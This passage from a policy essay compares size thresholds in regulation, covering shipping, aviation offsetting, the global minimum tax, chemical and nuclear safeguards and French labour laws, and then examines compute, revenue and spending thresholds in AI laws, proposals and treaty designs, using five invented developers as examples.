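Armstrong (2022), in *Climate Impacts of Exemptions to EUʼs Shipping Proposals*, argued that a ship's volume was a poor guide to its emissions near the EU's 5,000 GT threshold. He works for Transport & Environment, a campaign group, and used ship data from 2019. Ships of 4,500 to 5,000 GT emitted 3,983 tonnes each on average, while ships of 5,000 to 5,500 GT emitted 3,628 tonnes and had slightly weaker engines. Armstrong suggested charging any ship above 400 GT that emits more than 1,000 tonnes a year, and including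 the offshore vessels that service oil and gas fields. By his figures, this would raise coverage from 80 to 92 percent of emissions and add only 2,214 ships to the 13,123 already covered. More than a quarter of that gain comes from including large offshore vessels, which the EU had left out because of their type, rather than from changing the measure.

IMO planned to use the 5,000 gross tonnage threshold again for its Net-Zero Framework, which would have been the first worldwide price on an industry's greenhouse gases. The framework limits a ship's emissions per unit of energy used, and the limits tighten every year. A ship that exceeds them must use credits from cleaner ships or pay into a fund, initially at $100 or $380 a tonne depending on how far it exceeds them. An IMO committee approved the draft in April 2025. According to IMO, adoption needs two-thirds of the votes cast by parties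 to the relevant treaty annex, and the rules then take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object.

In October 2025, governments approved a Saudi motion to delay the decision on adopting the framework by a year. The United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the fee, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. Support recovered a little in the spring of 2026. Researchers at University College London counted 59 countries in favour of building on the framework and 51 that wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. If those 110 countries had voted the same way on adoption, 54 percent would have backed the framework.

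Delegates met again in London in the first week of December 2026 but did not adopt the framework. They approved a weaker outline from the chair as the likely basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes an outline that would replace the original two emissions limits with one, to be split in two at an unspecified date, and would let companies invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Talks resume in April 2027, and ships would first have to comply in 2030 at the earliest, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price*. Exempting small ships did not settle the dispute that blocked the framework, which was about whether to charge for carbon at all, with oil producers leading the opposition.

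### Airlines

Governments had more success with aviation, partly because they asked for less. CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, makes airlines pay for emission cuts elsewhere when international flights emit more than a baseline amount. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, agreed on it in 2016. The scheme has separate exemptions for small airlines and for states.

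Annex 16, Volume IV, of the convention on civil aviation sets duties for operators whose international flights emit more than 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Flights by aircraft with a take-off mass of 5,700 kilograms or less don't count, nor do humanitarian, medical and firefighting flights. International aviation emitted roughly 600 million tonnes in 2019, so even a thousand operators just below the threshold would account for less than 2 percent of that total. A new airline is exempt from offsetting for its first three years, but loses this exemption early if it emits more than 0.1 percent of the 2019 total, about 600,000 tonnes. Without that condition, a large new airline could undercut its rivals for three years.

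States could choose whether to join the scheme's pilot phase (2021 to 2023) and first phase (2024 to 2026). The number of participating states rose from 88 at the start to 129 in 2025, but China, India, Brazil and Russia stayed out. From 2027 the scheme becomes mandatory for any state that had more than 0.5 percent of the world's international air traffic in 2018, and for any other state needed to bring the share of traffic covered to 90 percent. ICAO measures traffic in tonne-kilometres, so a tonne of passengers or freight flown 1,000 kilometres counts as 1,000.

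The least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states are exempt unless they volunteer. These categories don't always reflect how much a country flies. The UN's list of small island developing states includes Singapore, one of the world's busiest air hubs, which joined CORSIA voluntarily. It is uncertain how well the mandatory phase will work, because China and Russia have formally objected to parts of the scheme and ICAO can't fine a government.

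CORSIA's most unusual feature is that it covers a route only if the countries at both ends participate. Suppose Norland and Sarrow take part and Estmark does not. Every airline flying between Norland and Sarrow has to offset its emissions on that route, including an airline from Estmark. Flights between Norland and Estmark are exempt, even for Norland's own airlines. Competitors on the same route therefore face the same rule, and an airline can't avoid it by moving its headquarters to Estmark.

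This fairness greatly reduces coverage. If participating states have a share *s* of all traffic and flights connect states at random, the share of traffic with a participant at both ends is *s*², so 80 percent participation covers only 64 percent of traffic. Real flights are far from random, but if a large state stays out, all its routes to participating countries are still exempt. A traveller from Norland to Sarrow who changes planes in Estmark also takes two exempt flights, which gives Estmark's airport a small advantage.

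How much an airline must offset depends on the whole industry's growth:

offset = E × (S − B) ÷ S

Here E is the airline's own emissions on covered routes, S is all airlines' emissions on those routes, and B is the baseline. The pandemic kept S below the 2019 baseline throughout the pilot phase, so airlines owed nothing. From 2024 the baseline is 85 percent of the 2019 level, and the fraction for 2024 was about 15 percent. An airline with a million tonnes on covered routes that year would owe offsets for about 150,000 tonnes, due by January 2028. Because airlines owed nothing at first, the early growth in membership is weak evidence of how many states would accept a scheme with substantial costs.

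### Multinational companies

Shipping and aviation rules can largely ignore who owns what, because a company's duties depend on its ships or flights. Tax rules have to consider ownership, because a company could otherwise stay under a size threshold by dividing itself into subsidiaries. The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries and territories agreed on in 2021, aims to make large multinationals pay at least 15 percent on their profits in each country where they operate. Under the model rules published that year by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, a group is covered if its worldwide revenue reached €750 million in at least two of the previous four years. The test uses the accounts of the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, so ten subsidiaries with revenue of €200 million each count as one group with €2 billion, minus whatever they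 sell to one another.

Looking at four years also makes the threshold harder to avoid. A group can't stay below it by delaying a few sales from December to January, and one exceptional year doesn't bring a smaller group under the rules. When two groups merge, the rules add together their revenues from earlier years, so the merged group doesn't start with a blank record. A group could still split into companies with separate owners, but that takes much more than paperwork.

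The OECD had already used the €750 million threshold in a 2015 rule that required large groups to report their profits and taxes in each country. *Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting*, which set out the rule, estimated that the threshold would exempt 85 to 90 percent of multinational groups, while the rest controlled about 90 percent of corporate revenue. Because the tax reused this threshold, tax offices already had a list of most of the companies concerned. The estimate only covers revenue, though, and a small group with very profitable patents may shift a lot of profit for its size.

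A covered group can also choose to owe no extra tax in any country where it averages less than €10 million in revenue and less than €1 million in profit. The model rules include a backstop for when the parent company's own country does not collect the tax.

### Chemicals and nuclear material

Unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide, chemicals and nuclear materials differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and negotiators set different levels for them.

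The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, forbids states to make or keep chemical weapons. Ordinary factories use many of the same ingredients, so its Verification Annex sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A laboratory may make up to 100 grams of these a year for research or medicine without a declaration, and a state's total stock for permitted purposes may not exceed one tonne. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses. A plant must declare these above one kilogram, 100 kilograms or one tonne a year, depending on the chemical, and becomes open to routine inspection at ten times that amount. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants must declare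 production above 30 tonnes a year and can be inspected above 200 tonnes.

A declaration costs much less than an inspection, so negotiators could ask smaller plants for one. As a result, inspectors know about many sites they have no routine right to visit. The ban itself applies to any quantity, and any party may request a challenge inspection at any site in another party's territory. No state did so in the convention's first 25 years.

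The Chemical Weapons Convention's tonnage thresholds would have done little to stop Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and killed 13 people. The attack needed only a few kilograms, while inspections for most industrial ingredients start at tonnes. The convention was not yet in force, but even if it had been, a group hiding a weapons laboratory would have been very unlikely to declare its chemicals. Japan needed a criminal law that applied to everyone and police who could enforce it.

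States without nuclear weapons that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. In the 1970s, many of those states had almost nothing to check, and the agency began to offer them a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspended most of the usual duties. A state qualified if it had no material in a nuclear facility and held less than one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, less than 10 tonnes of natural uranium and less than 20 tonnes of thorium.

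The one-kilogram limit uses a weighted count. A kilogram of plutonium counts in full. For uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the enrichment, and below 20 percent the formula is

counted weight = actual weight × 5 × (enrichment)²

If a state has 100 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4 percent, a typical level for reactor fuel, the uranium counts as 100 × 5 × 0.04² = 0.8 kilograms, which is below the limit. At 20 percent enrichment, the same 100 kilograms would count as 20 kilograms.

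The plutonium limit is one kilogram, well below the IAEA's estimate of about eight kilograms as the amount from which someone could make a bomb. The limit for natural uranium is 10 tonnes, which leaves no margin because the agency's corresponding figure is the same, although turning that uranium into a weapon would take an enrichment plant or a reactor.

The larger weakness was that the IAEA could not check whether a state qualified for the exemption and had to rely on the state's own word. Under the original protocol, the state didn't have to submit a first inventory of its nuclear material, and the agency could not carry out routine inspections. The state had to give only six months' notice before it brought nuclear material into a new facility.

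The agency's secretariat raised this with its governing board in 2005. The timing was awkward because Saudi Arabia had just obtained a protocol in June, after Western governments had pressed it to accept more checks. In September the board agreed that the arrangement was a weakness in the safeguards system. It kept the same quantity limits but required states below them to submit an inventory, accept inspections, and report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. A state that already had a facility, or planned one, could no longer use the protocol.

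An exemption can be much harder to withdraw than to grant. Each protocol was an agreement between the IAEA and one state, so the board couldn't impose the new terms on its own. Most states accepted them over the following years, but some kept the old version for a long time. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol only at the end of 2024, while it was completing its first research reactor.

### How firms respond to a line

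Shipbuilders call vessels designed to stay just below a limit "paragraph ships", after the paragraphs of the regulations they avoid. *The tonnage game*, published by IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, reports many ships of 199, 299, 499 and 1,599 GT. A cargo ship on international voyages needs several extra safety certificates above 500 GT. Smaller ships can also sail with less qualified officers, so adding one cubic metre to a ship just below a threshold can be expensive.

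Under an older American measurement system, designers found ways to enlarge ships without raising their official tonnage. A notice in the Federal Register (1998), the US government's official journal, says this often made the vessels less safe and less efficient. The 1969 convention was meant to replace such systems with a truer measure of size, but designers can still lower a ship's tonnage by reducing its enclosed volume. Crew cabins count towards that volume, so a law meant to protect sailors can give owners a reason to build smaller cabins. ITF, the transport workers' union federation, was concerned enough about the effects on crew to submit its *Short study on the 1969 TM Convention's impacts on crew well-being* (2012) to IMO.

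Some owners may also be keeping ships just below the EU's 5,000 GT threshold. Of the 2,238 tankers, ferries and passenger ships that the European Commission considered adding first, 32 percent were between 4,000 and 4,999 GT. But large ships last about 25 years, and owners had ordered many of these before the EU chose its threshold in 2015. Comparing ships built before and after that year would give more convincing evidence.

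The best-known measurement of this behaviour comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses these laws to estimate what regulation costs. In its data on French manufacturing in 2000, about 400 firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50.

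Suppose each employee above 49 adds €2,000 a year to a firm's profit, and the rules that apply from 50 employees cost a firm €20,000 a year. A firm that would otherwise choose 55 employees would gain only €12,000 from the last six, so it stops at 49. A firm that would choose 65 gains €32,000 from the last 16, so it crosses the threshold. The break-even point is 59, so firms that would have had 50 to 58 employees all stop at 49. If the rules cost more, more firms would stop at 49 and the gap in firm sizes above it would be wider.

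The study estimates the cost of the laws from the crowd of firms just below 50 workers, the gap just above, and any shortage of larger firms. It assumes that without the laws, the number of firms would follow a power law, falling by the same proportion with each doubling of size. This assumption is combined with a model in which better managers run larger firms, and the model is fitted to data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. A one-off cost of crossing the line would affect mainly the firms near it, while a cost for every worker would also make all larger firms smaller.

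"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labour laws that take effect at 50 employees cost covered firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4 percent of GDP if wages are as slow to fall as they are in France, or 0.9 percent if wages adjust freely. The difference is largely due to unemployment, and it depends much more on the model than the clustering of firms at 49 employees does. The estimates leave out any benefit to workers from having a works council or a safer factory.

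Some of the firms that report just under 50 employees may actually have more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?*, compared the numbers firms declared with payroll records and concluded that under-reporting explains much of the clustering below the threshold. The law would then distort the real size of firms less than it appears to, but it would also reach fewer firms than it should. A regulator that relies on companies to measure themselves needs a second source, such as payroll records, to check their figures.

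The actors that change their behavior to avoid a threshold are mostly the ones already near it. A French firm with 500 workers won't shrink to 49 to avoid a works council, and an airline that emits a million tonnes won't cut its emissions to 10,000 to avoid offsets. This limits how much activity escapes the rules, as long as most of it belongs to actors far above the threshold.

### When small actors matter

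The €750 million threshold works well because revenue is so unevenly distributed. It exempts nearly nine in ten groups but only about a tenth of revenue. Ships are more alike in size, so the EU's threshold exempts only four in ten ships yet leaves out 13 percent of emissions. Moving a threshold up or down can't do much about this, because when activity is spread fairly evenly, a regulator must either cover many actors or leave out a large share of the activity.

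A better unit of measurement can make a threshold more effective. Armstrong's comparison suggests that an emissions limit would catch some dirty ships that a volume limit misses, and the IAEA's formula separates reactor fuel from material close to bomb grade. The unit must also be hard to manipulate. A threshold that counts a whole corporate group over several years is harder to evade than one based on the number of employees a firm reports on its own form.

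The share of activity a threshold covers is the right test for a danger like climate change, which depends on the total. For sarin or plutonium, it is better to ask how much damage one actor could do while staying below the threshold. A limit for each actor is also safe only if actors can't easily combine what they have. One kilogram of plutonium is too little for a bomb, but eight holders with nearly a kilogram each could come close to the IAEA's figure if they pooled it.

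How quickly a developer can cross a threshold also matters. Six months' notice of a new nuclear facility gave little assurance when inspectors had never seen the state's inventory. Annual reports from Pipit Labs would likewise give little assurance if it could go from well below a compute threshold to well above it in a single training run before the next report was due.

Governments can regulate small actors without treating them like large ones. Chemical plants must file declarations at 30 tonnes and face inspection at 200. Since 2005, the IAEA has asked states with very little nuclear material for an inventory without requiring full safeguards. An AI agreement could likewise require developers to register training runs well below the size at which it requires testing. The registration threshold would need to be based on an estimate of what a model of that size could do if handled carelessly,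 with a larger safety margin if training methods were improving quickly.

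## Thresholds that pick out the largest AI developers

Legislators and treaty drafters have used or proposed four measures to decide which AI developers a rule covers: training compute, revenue, research spending, and a model's performance on capability tests. Only capability tests measure danger directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Most laws and drafts therefore combine training compute with revenue or spending.

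### What each measure can show

A developer can calculate training compute from the size of its model and data, or from its hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the training run achieves 40 percent of that, so the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has the exact figures in its logs. If it rents the chips, the data centre's owner also knows how many it used and for how long, and a regulator can compare the two records. Everyone else has to estimate the total, because most leading developers no longer publish it. Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, even when the count is exact.

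Revenue is much easier to check, since companies already report it to auditors and tax offices. It indicates whether a company can afford paperwork, but doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. A revenue threshold can also miss a developer until late, because a start-up can raise a billion dollars and train a leading model before it has sold anything.

A threshold based on research spending would cover that start-up. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Auditors could check the spending, but companies rarely report AI research separately, and a company that trains models on the same chips it rents to customers must decide how much of their cost to count as research. A fixed dollar threshold would also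 be a problem for an international agreement because a billion dollars pays for more engineers in some countries than in others.

Evaluators might measure capability by testing whether a model can break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. They need access to the model and some agreement about which results are alarming. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to using such tests to decide whether a law applies. Dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. And if finding one brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. This objection doesn't apply to a law that covers a company because of its size and then requires it to test.

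### Thresholds in current law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It can argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, as explained in *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington. Whatever its revenue, the developer of a presumed or designated model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright begin at about 10²³ FLOP.

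California set its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), traces the threshold to President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later rescinded. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP. Supporters of an earlier California bill with the same threshold mostly defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

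SB 53 puts basic duties on every frontier developer. Each must publish some facts about any model it releases, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and it must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

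The revenue level was negotiated. A California State Assembly committee first added a revenue test at $100 million, to spare small start-ups. In the final law, the legislature wrote that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used different tests. According to CSIS, it covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP whose training compute cost at least $100 million, as well as cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* replaced these tests with California's two levels, almost word for word. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities. Large frontier developers must also file a statement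 identifying their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same two levels as the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and requires large developers to have a safety framework from January 2028. CSIS notes that Illinois also requires outside evaluation, which California and New York leave optional. A developer that knows its level in one of the three states therefore knows its level in the others, although the duties vary.

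### Drafts in Congress and the companies behind them

In June 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of a federal law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft keeps California's compute threshold and its $500 million level for large developers, but it exempts any company with revenue of $50 million or less, even if it trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. At the speed in the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A company with less than $50 million in revenue could pay for that only with investors' money, so the exemption would help a few heavily funded start-ups, whose models could be as capable as anyone's.

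AI companies have also made proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), also from June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. By early November, Anthropic had turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The draft, one of several competing proposals, would override some state laws on AI risk.

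Anthropic has a commercial interest in where this threshold falls. The new duties would apply to Anthropic, but it already publishes safety frameworks and reports on its models, so they would probably cost it less than they would cost a rival that publishes neither. A single federal law would also spare it from following several state laws. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Anthropic presents its early compliance to investors as an advantage.

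Self-interest doesn't make Anthropic's proposal weak. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and it would require outside evaluation and lead to some way of blocking dangerous models. It is more useful to check whom the proposal leaves out. A developer is covered only if it meets both the compute test and one of the financial tests, so a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would be exempt. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for such a model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later.

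Other companies have influenced the rules less openly. CSIS finds that largely the same few firms, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views to regulators in both the United States and Europe. This may be one reason the resulting laws have so much in common.

### Why a ban needs a different threshold

Treaty proposals that aim to stop dangerous training set their limits far lower. In the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need approval and monitoring. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, one percent of the level at which California starts to require reports, would be illegal. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are below every compute threshold in the three state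 laws and below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also expect training methods to improve, so that by the time an agreement takes effect, training with 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a more capable model than it does today. To slow that improvement, their agreement would also restrict some AI research.

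The proposal would also bar anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of full speed, they would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The limit would therefore do little to stop someone from training a small model without approval, but it would make a secret training run large enough to be banned very slow. Using less precise arithmetic or linking several small clusters would speed up training.

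The gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ partly reflects disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but reports and bans would need different thresholds even if everyone agreed. A reporting rule that covers too many developers wastes some of their time and the regulator's. A ban that covers too many stops useful work, and one that covers too few may let someone build the model it was meant to prevent. Within one agreement, the reporting threshold should be lower than the ban threshold, much as chemical plants must file declarations at production levels well below those that trigger inspections.

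A government can wait for last year's accounts before it asks a company for a safety framework, but it has to enforce a ban before training starts, when a new developer may have no revenue and there is no model to test. Companies also have much more reason to hide from a ban than from a reporting duty. A ban therefore needs a measure that inspectors can check for themselves. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors track where AI chips are and how they are used.

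Some treaty designs require more than reporting but stop short of a ban. Scholefield and colleagues recommend one in which strict oversight begins at a compute threshold. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Because the consequence of crossing the threshold would depend on the audits, setting it at the wrong level would do less damage than making the same mistake with a ban.

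### Five invented developers

Five invented developers show how much the choice of test matters. Halden AI is the large developer from the earlier examples, and Pipit Labs is the small one. Tern is a start-up with rich investors and hardly any customers. Oxbow Motors is a carmaker with a modest AI laboratory that sells nothing. Quill sells a popular model that it trained efficiently.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Total revenue | Revenue from AI | AI research spending |
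|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden AI | 3 × 10²⁶ | $8 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| Tern | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | $10 million | $10 million | $1.2 billion |
| Oxbow Motors | 2 × 10²⁵ | $40 billion | $0 | $300 million |
| Quill | 4 × 10²⁵ | $700 million | $700 million | $600 million |
| Pipit Labs | 2 × 10²⁴ | $5 million | $5 million | $20 million |

Suppose also that evaluators find the models from Halden, Tern and Pipit could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Pipit's model is small, but Pipit trained it largely on biology. The results below assume that all five developers fall within each rule's territorial scope.

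| Test | Halden | Tern | Oxbow | Quill | Pipit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: above 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only if designated |
| California, New York and Illinois: above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | All duties | Basic duties | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| House draft: above 10²⁶ FLOP and $50 million in revenue | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
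| Anthropic's proposal: above 10²⁵ FLOP and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Company-based proposal: above $1 billion in research | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Treaty ban: above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Tested capability: help with a biological weapon | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

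The tests give the most conflicting results for Tern, which has trained a model half the size of Halden's but would be completely exempt under the House draft because it has few customers. Oxbow has five times Halden's revenue and a much weaker model, which is why no proposal here relies on revenue alone. The treaty ban is the only size test that covers Pipit's dangerous model. The EU could designate that model, but only if someone first noticed what it could do.

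### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law should apply to a developer because of what the company is, and should then cover all of the company's risky activities. They think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers, because AI companies keep changing their models and the software around them after release. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little after it leaves the factory. But a failure elsewhere in a bank can make its products dangerous overnight, so many banking rules apply to the bank as a whole.

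Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's poorly guarded training method. An employee might sabotage the systems the company relies on for safety. Two models might be harmless separately but dangerous together, for example if one is good at carrying out long plans and the other can answer detailed questions about pathogens. A law that considered each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

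Applying rules to companies rather than models also avoids having to decide when a model is new. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a rule that requires a report for each new model must say how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found, and before any decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. They also expect a spending threshold to need less updating, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

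Halden could try to avoid such a law by dividing its spending among six subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. A law for the largest developers would not be enough if many companies behind the frontier could build dangerous models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they don't have a good solution to this problem. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own, because the newest risks would appear at those companies first.

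Their threshold also has some of the vagueness they criticize in others. It counts research on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at roughly human level, and a company could argue at length about which projects qualify. This would matter little for Halden, which spends five times the threshold, but a lot for a company that spends about $1 billion.

Government laboratories are a bigger difficulty for an international agreement. A military project may have no revenue and a secret budget, so a test based on company accounts would probably miss it. California and New York exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the United States and China want assurance about each other's government projects, they need a limit that applies to whoever uses the chips.

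The state laws already combine the two approaches. SB 53 applies to developers of large models, but it also requires their safety frameworks to describe the company's internal governance and how the company protects unreleased models. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a combination like this a sensible step towards a law based fully on companies.

### Counting affiliates together

If a law counted each company separately, Halden could put its training in one subsidiary and its sales in another. The first would have a huge model and no revenue, like Tern, and the second would have $8 billion in revenue and no model. The group would then have only basic duties under California's rules. SB 53 prevents this by adding up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" it. New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's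 *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition, and the global minimum tax similarly uses the ultimate parent's accounts.

Because the test is control, the revenue of an investor with a large minority stake usually doesn't count toward the developer's total. Halden could own 30 percent of Tern and supply all its chips without having its revenue added to Tern's. That is reasonable if Tern makes its own decisions, but a regulator would need to know about the contracts between the two companies, as well as the shares, to be sure that it does.

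Counting a whole group's revenue can also bring in companies that hardly sell any AI. If Oxbow trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, its car sales would make it a large frontier developer under California's law. Anthropic's proposal avoids this by counting only revenue from AI. Its scope provisions don't mention affiliates, but a federal law based on them would need to.

SB 53 may have a gap because it adds affiliates together for revenue but defines a frontier developer by how much computing power "the person has used". Suppose one Halden subsidiary trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and passes it to another, which trains it further with 6 × 10²⁵. The finished model has taken 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but each subsidiary could claim that it used less than the threshold. A court might well reject that claim, since the law's definition of a frontier model counts both stages. A treaty could prevent this dispute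 by counting all the compute that a corporate group uses on a model.

### What a compute count leaves out

Until recently, developers used about 99 percent of training compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates from 2025 that later stages, known as post-training, had grown to between 10 and 20 percent of the total. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and post-training makes up 20 percent of the total, training takes about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in all, which is over California's threshold. All three state laws count post-training, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train a model it has already released.

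Other work is harder to classify. Many developers use one model to write training material, called synthetic data, for the next. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on post-training and 1 × 10²⁵ on synthetic data. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the total might be 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. The preamble to the EU AI Act counts it, which would make the total 10.5 × 10²⁵. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed training runs and about models that keep learning after release. They warn that states with identical thresholds could cover different models if they answered these questions differently.

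Thresholds based on training compute leave out inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model. Models that reason before they answer often do better when they have more time, so a small one can sometimes match a much larger one. OpenAI's o3-mini equalled the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that training o3-mini took close to 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer could also run hundreds of small models together on one task. Lowering the threshold would cover some of these systems, but also many harmless models. A limit on large chip clusters would apply to running models as well as training them, but it would also affect ordinary commercial use.

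Internal use creates a different gap. Under SB 53, releasing a model means making it available to someone outside the company, so a developer that uses a model only internally does not have to publish the report required at release. It still counts as a frontier developer once it starts training the model, and large frontier developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. Tern's revenue is too low for that requirement to apply. Tern might use a powerful model to design a better training method, then train its next model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model should be covered because a covered model helped create it.

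### How many developers are above each threshold

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the training compute of notable models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch listed three models from two developers above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so about eighteen models, some from the same companies, were above the European threshold of 10²⁵.

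These figures are probably too low. All three models above 10²⁶ came out in 2025, and the list has no model from Anthropic or Google at that level, not even Anthropic's Mythos. The most likely explanation is that outsiders don't have enough information to estimate the compute of the newest models. SB 53 applies based on the compute a developer actually uses, whether or not Epoch can estimate it, so it may cover more developers than xAI and OpenAI, the only two that CSIS concludes it would cover in practice.

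Counting developers by research spending is even harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems, but they don't say how many spend more than $1 billion a year. New York may soon have a more reliable list of the largest developers, since from January 2027 those developers will have to file disclosure statements before they develop, release or operate a frontier model there.

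## Whether exempting small developers makes agreement easier

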